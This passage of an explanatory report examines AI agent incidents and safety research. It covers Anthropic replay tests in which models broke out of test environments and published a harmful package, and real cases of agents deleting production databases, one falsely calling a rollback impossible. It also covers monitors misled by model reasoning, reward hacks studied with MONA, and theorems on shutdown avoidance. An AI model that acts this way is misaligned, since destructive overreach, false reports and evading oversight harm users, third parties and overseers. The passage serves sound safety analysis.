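In July, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to the model's false belief, which the prompt had encouraged. For the September assessment, researchers tested that explanation by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence in isolation, as the models in the gene-network experiments could with a single decisive result.

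If the false belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less likely. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, as before. Only a direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

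The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. The evidence therefore supports the explanation that the model had settled on a course more than the explanation that an earlier false belief led to the attack. The model could have stopped at any point before it published the package. Short-sightedness doesn't explain well why an agent would pursue a distant payoff through more than a thousand steps. Its choices gave too little weight to the harm to outsiders, and a longer horizon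 doesn't correct that.

### Three more incidents in the same tests

After failing to find the hidden text, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the company's website was real, then downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. In replays, the model acted against the site 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real lowered this only to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. An explicit ban from the operator lowered it to zero.

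The evidence in this case points to an unclear instruction combined with a false belief about permission. Opus 4.7 assumed that a system it could reach must belong to the exercise, and questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays.

In the third incident, the test software shut down the target of an internal research model partway through its task. The model ran experiments to test whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name. In July, Anthropic cited this stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but when the researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

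They then gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. When they replayed the run from the point where the model found its target gone, it used the command within four turns every time. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration mistake. It then attacked an outside system and tried to give up seven more times during the run. During the incidents, both models had more access than they should have and lacked a working way to stop.

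### What the new tests measure

Anthropic's earlier tests had not warned it of behaviour this severe, so it added new ones to its standard checks before release. One test sets a capture-the-flag task on a simulated internet, with the only solution outside the permitted systems. It records whether the model takes at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another gives the model coding tasks that it can't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment. The table shows the percentage of runs with each behaviour:

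| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary but did something severely harmful in a third of the other runs, so the two scores don't measure a single tendency towards recklessness. Neither score separates reversible from irreversible harm. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. In the capture-the-flag test, the models did severe harm only in runs where they treated the systems or the people as fake, and in these tests they were right.

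Training seems to affect this behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that included impossible ones, where only accepting failure was rewarded. It trained the other without those tasks and penalised it for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, but now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more of these tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

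### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had ordered a freeze on changes while using Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live production database. According to posts quoted by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible.

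The posts document the freeze instruction and the deletion, but not what the agent assumed about the database beforehand. The instruction should have been enough to stop the agent whatever it assumed. The evidence therefore points most strongly to missing permission limits and gives little reason to blame an unclear instruction. It can't show whether the agent was short-sighted.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed, so SaaStr sensibly recommends recovery procedures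 that don't depend on an AI system's knowledge. Replit responded by separating development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### A cleanup that deleted the original

The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described a similar loss in February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude advised him to keep the new site's setup separate from that of DataTalks.Club, a course platform that held two and a half years of student work, but he chose to share one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

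Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent worked, he copied over the old Terraform folder so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through AWS. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the whole platform, including the database and its automatic snapshots.

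Fortune (2026) attributes the incident to a setup mistake made on the new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real. That explains the duplicates but does not fully explain the deletion. The command became dangerous when the old state file replaced the one Terraform had just created. With the newer file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

This case comes closest to a choice by local score, because the agent gave tidiness as its reason before it acted. But looking further ahead would not have helped while the agent assumed that the state file listed only duplicates. It needed to read the list of planned deletions. The evidence supports the view that the agent acted on a false belief it hadn't checked. It doesn't show that the agent would have kept that belief if challenged, because nobody challenged it before the deletion. Permissions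 also mattered, because the agent could run the command without a person's approval of the list.

AWS support first said that the database and all its snapshots were gone, then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. AWS used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself and keeps backups outside Terraform. Software restores a copy of the database every day to check that the backup works.

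### An action with an undo on one route only

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes software for car rental businesses. He was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

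The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. If this explanation is right, the agent committed prematurely, because checking which system used the volume would have revealed the mistake.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately and could not be undone. The action's name alone therefore did not show whether it was reversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

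The evidence for missing permission limits is strong. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that its setup process hadn't made the choice obvious. According to Abdelwahab, the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act but don't limit the actions available there, so a token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

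More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

### When lost data comes back

In all three deletion cases, someone declared the data lost while a usable copy still existed. A collection of incidents based on first reports would therefore overcount permanent losses. But the owners couldn't have relied on these copies in advance, because they didn't know about them or couldn't see them. An untested undo is a weak reason to call an action reversible when someone is deciding whether to let an agent proceed.

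Recovering the data also didn't undo everything that happened in the meantime. The course platform was offline for about a day. PocketOS's customers had no booking records for people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent a day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Other reported losses may be permanent, although the accounts are second-hand. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The deletion erased months of work, and the release was weeks away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI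 agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### How far the reports can be trusted

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, even in a large collection such as the 188 cases of damage without an attacker in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Anthropic's review comes closer to giving a rate. It initially found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in 23,501. But this is not the risk for an agent that finds an open connection and can't complete its task, because many of those runs may have involved neither condition. The initial search also missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident.

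Which incidents become public depends on who looks for them and who chooses to publish. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

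The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report that attributed a 13-hour outage in December 2025 to an AI agent. Amazon instead blames user error, in the form of a role with misconfigured access, and describes the outage as a limited interruption to one service in one region. A misconfigured role would explain how an agent could delete the system, but not why it would choose to. Amazon now requires peer review before production access, which addresses the access problem.

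An agent's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of what caused it. The PocketOS agent's "confession" is a plausible answer to an angry user's question, and the model may have inferred it from the same record that Crane could read. The Anthropic replays show how much such answers depend on the question. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had authorization, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

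Reasoning written before an action can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept calling the internet a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%.

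## Whether a shorter horizon makes an agent safer

Agents in the knowledge-graph tests fell into fewer traps when they looked further ahead, yet some safety researchers want to train agents over shorter horizons. They worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. An agent that learns to plan many steps ahead can also learn reward hacks that take many steps and that its supervisors don't recognize.

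*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step reward hacks, such as a chatbot flattering its user, from multi-step ones. A multi-step hack combines at least two actions that earn the reward together but not separately, such as blocking a camera and then doing what the camera was there to prevent. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, partly because early steps can interfere with how people evaluate later ones.

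### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or another model:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make it without seeing what the action leads to. The agent is greedy, but its score includes the overseer's judgment of long-term value. Developers do something similar when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies.

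Suppose a coding agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 if they are correct, but the program passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the total rewards are 0.7 and 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.1, so the agent has no reason to make the tests trivial. Unless the overseer rewards thoroughness, the agent has no reason to make them thorough either, and their quality depends on the model's existing habits.

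Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### What the experiments found

The coding example follows one of their experiments, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. When asked to sort a list, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to write incorrect solutions so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting less like ordinary use.

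In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

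The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that score. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

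These two experiments have only two steps each. A longer one, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the main result from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating their full training runs. Heath also replaced their ideal overseer with a learned one. The table shows how often each agent behaved in each way, in per cent:

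| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The ideal overseer's approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The 99.9% figure therefore shows that an agent can learn from an overseer who knows what to do, but it is little evidence of how an agent would perform on tasks where nobody knows what to do.

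Heath's result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. The learned overseer also relied on a classifier trained to recognize hacking, while MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognize hacking.

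Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled into it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation where people can't measure outcomes reliably. There is less reason to accept the limitation in Go, because the rules define winning exactly.

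MONA agents can still do better than their overseers. If the approval equals the value of continuing as an expert would, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as that expert, as with greedy choice by other good scores. But this result measures success by the environment's own reward, and the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants to happen. In Camera Dropbox, the environment's reward favours blocking the camera, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly and approved accordingly would teach the agent to cheat.

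A shorter training horizon doesn't always mean less reward or fewer hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 and an agent that considers two earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the good path, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the bad one. In the same way, a short-sighted agent can reach a hack by accident if the first step happens to bring an immediate reward.

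MONA also offers little protection against harm that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small to cause unacceptable harm, but deleting a production database can take one command. Whether the agent learns to avoid that command depends entirely on the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

MONA trains agents over a shorter horizon. In January 2025, its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for existing systems and advised better monitoring first. Agents have since become capable of longer schemes, such as Claude Mythos 5's publication of a harmful package. Anthropic's replays don't show whether training over a shorter horizon would have prevented it.

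### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer who can't judge an action might want to see what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary. They used the result as the approval for that summary. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decision.

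They therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect that a less restrictive method will often be best, in which the overseer judges how useful the action would be to a capable agent. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack. Simulating the agent's future actions restores most of the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, and using real outcomes can restore all of them.

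Simulating an action's consequences can make an agent safer when a person sees the result before the agent acts and can reject, for example, a deletion. It can make the agent less safe if the simulated outcomes are used as training rewards, because over thousands of them the agent can learn which actions make the outcomes look good.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

The case against long horizons also draws on theorems about power. In this small environment, an agent can let itself be switched off or enter a hall that leads to two rooms:

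```
start --> off
start --> hall --> room A
          hall --> room B
```

The agent stays forever in whichever of "off", room A or room B it reaches. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, only the reward in that final state matters. Suppose the three states have different rewards. In two thirds of the ways to assign those rewards to the states, the highest is in one of the rooms, so the optimal agent avoids being switched off. With nine rooms, it does so in 90% of the assignments.

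*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible long-run outcomes that contains a relabelled copy of the set available after a second action, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then, for any reward function, the first action, which leads to more outcomes, is optimal under at least as many shuffled versions of that function as the second. The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that sees the complete state, and an optimal policy.

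"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average return an agent could achieve over many possible goals, leaving out the reward for its current state. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent has a power of 1/2 when switched off and 2/3 when in a hall that leads to two rooms, because it can choose the better room. An optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that gives it more power. In one of the paper's examples, that action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

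The effect depends on the horizon. An agent that counts only the next reward compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the hall, and if rewards are random, each is equally likely to be higher. A short horizon therefore removes this reason to resist being switched off. It also removes a reason to be careful. The same theory suggests that far-sighted optimal agents tend not to break a vase, because breaking it leaves them fewer options.

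### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power, and that trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the theory to agents that don't choose optimally, including some that learn from experience. The extension relies on how easily changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramar that, under their assumptions, an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

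These results still don't show what a particular language model will do. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as undesirable, and notes Turner's own argument that trained agents don't necessarily pursue reward.

Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) objects to counting shuffled rewards. An agent that values "off" at 3 and the rooms at 2 and 1 will let itself be switched off, whatever agents with other values would choose. The count would be informative if training were equally likely to produce any arrangement of rewards, but developers choose rewards and training data with a purpose. Turner and colleagues also recognize that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

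Thorstad's "Dreamland" example makes the problem with counting states clearer. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a set of ten harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. With the two rooms, the agent now has 12 places to stay, so on average the best reward is in Dreamland in ten of 12 cases. If this worked on a real agent, designers would have an easy way to make agents accept being switched off. It seems more likely that a real agent would treat all ten states as equivalent, which would make the count a poor guide to its behaviour and weaken predictions about shutdown that rest on the count alone.

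Thorstad also argues that finding power useful is different from pursuing it at any cost, just as someone can find money useful without robbing a bank. As evidence that models understand this difference, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused a suggestion to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will act during a long task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, wrote that attacking a real registry would be wrong and then attacked one.

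*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in the idea that many goals favour gaining power, but suggests that the idea will predict behaviour better where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that edits files under narrow permissions has few such opportunities.

### Whose options stay open

Designers who want agents to keep options open have to specify whose options they mean. Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud account. It creates a spare login for itself and removes the other administrators. Every file is still recoverable and the agent can do everything it could do before, but the staff can no longer restore the files or stop the agent. Switching the agent off would remove all of its options but none of the staff's. A penalty for lost options that counts only what the agent can still achieve would treat the shutdown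 as a loss, but not the removal of the administrators.

Turner and colleagues prove results about the agent's own options and say they don't yet formally understand when gaining power takes it away from others. They cite earlier experiments in which agents that minimized a person's influence over a game became hostile, while agents that maximized it became helpful. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Despite that possibility, people need a rule that protects them directly, such as a requirement that staff can always restore their data and stop the agent. Such a rule needs exceptions, because one person's option to recover a file can conflict with another's right to have it deleted.

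### Three different horizons

Much of the disagreement comes from using "horizon" for three things. The training horizon determines which later rewards affect what an agent learns. The simulation horizon is how far ahead the agent predicts before it acts, and the judgement horizon is how far ahead someone weighs the consequences. FLARE, the planning method from the knowledge-graph tests, lengthens the simulation horizon without training the model. MONA shortens the training horizon but keeps the judgement horizon long.

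The evidence that lookahead avoids traps doesn't count directly against MONA, since an agent trained with MONA could still simulate several steps before acting. But the agent could also find a harmful scheme by simulating ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite a related warning by Richard Ngo that a model trained over short horizons may still learn to plan towards goals of its own.

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server. Deleting old backups earns 10 points immediately, and compressing logs earns 4. The overseer estimates a 5% chance that the company will need the deleted backups and lose 400 points. The approval for deleting them is therefore −0.05 × 400 = −20, and the approval for compressing the logs is 0. Adding the immediate points gives −10 for deleting and 4 for compressing, so the agent learns to compress the logs. Its training horizon is one step and it doesn't need to simulate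 anything, but the overseer may have considered the next five years.

If the overseer wrongly assumes that newer backups exist, the approval for deleting the old ones is also 0. The total is now 10 for deleting them and 4 for compressing the logs, so the agent learns to delete the only copies. With ordinary reinforcement learning over enough realistic simulations, the agent would lose data in 5% of the runs in which it deleted the backups. Deleting them would earn −10 on average, so it would learn to compress the logs despite the overseer's mistake.

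Ordinary reinforcement learning fails in a different case, when only reported losses count and the agent can switch off the reports. Deleting the backups and hiding the loss then earns 10 points, so the agent has a reason to learn this two-step hack. Under MONA, it gains nothing from switching off the reports unless the overseer approves. A longer training horizon is therefore safer when developers can measure outcomes reliably but can't foresee them, and a shorter one is safer when overseers can foresee outcomes well but agents can manipulate the measurements.

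Developers who use MONA can still investigate losses and correct the overseer's assumptions before the next round of training. But if they turn each run's outcome directly into approval, they recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer's approval shapes the agent only during training, so on a live server a person or program still has to check before the deletion that another copy exists and that the staff can restore it.
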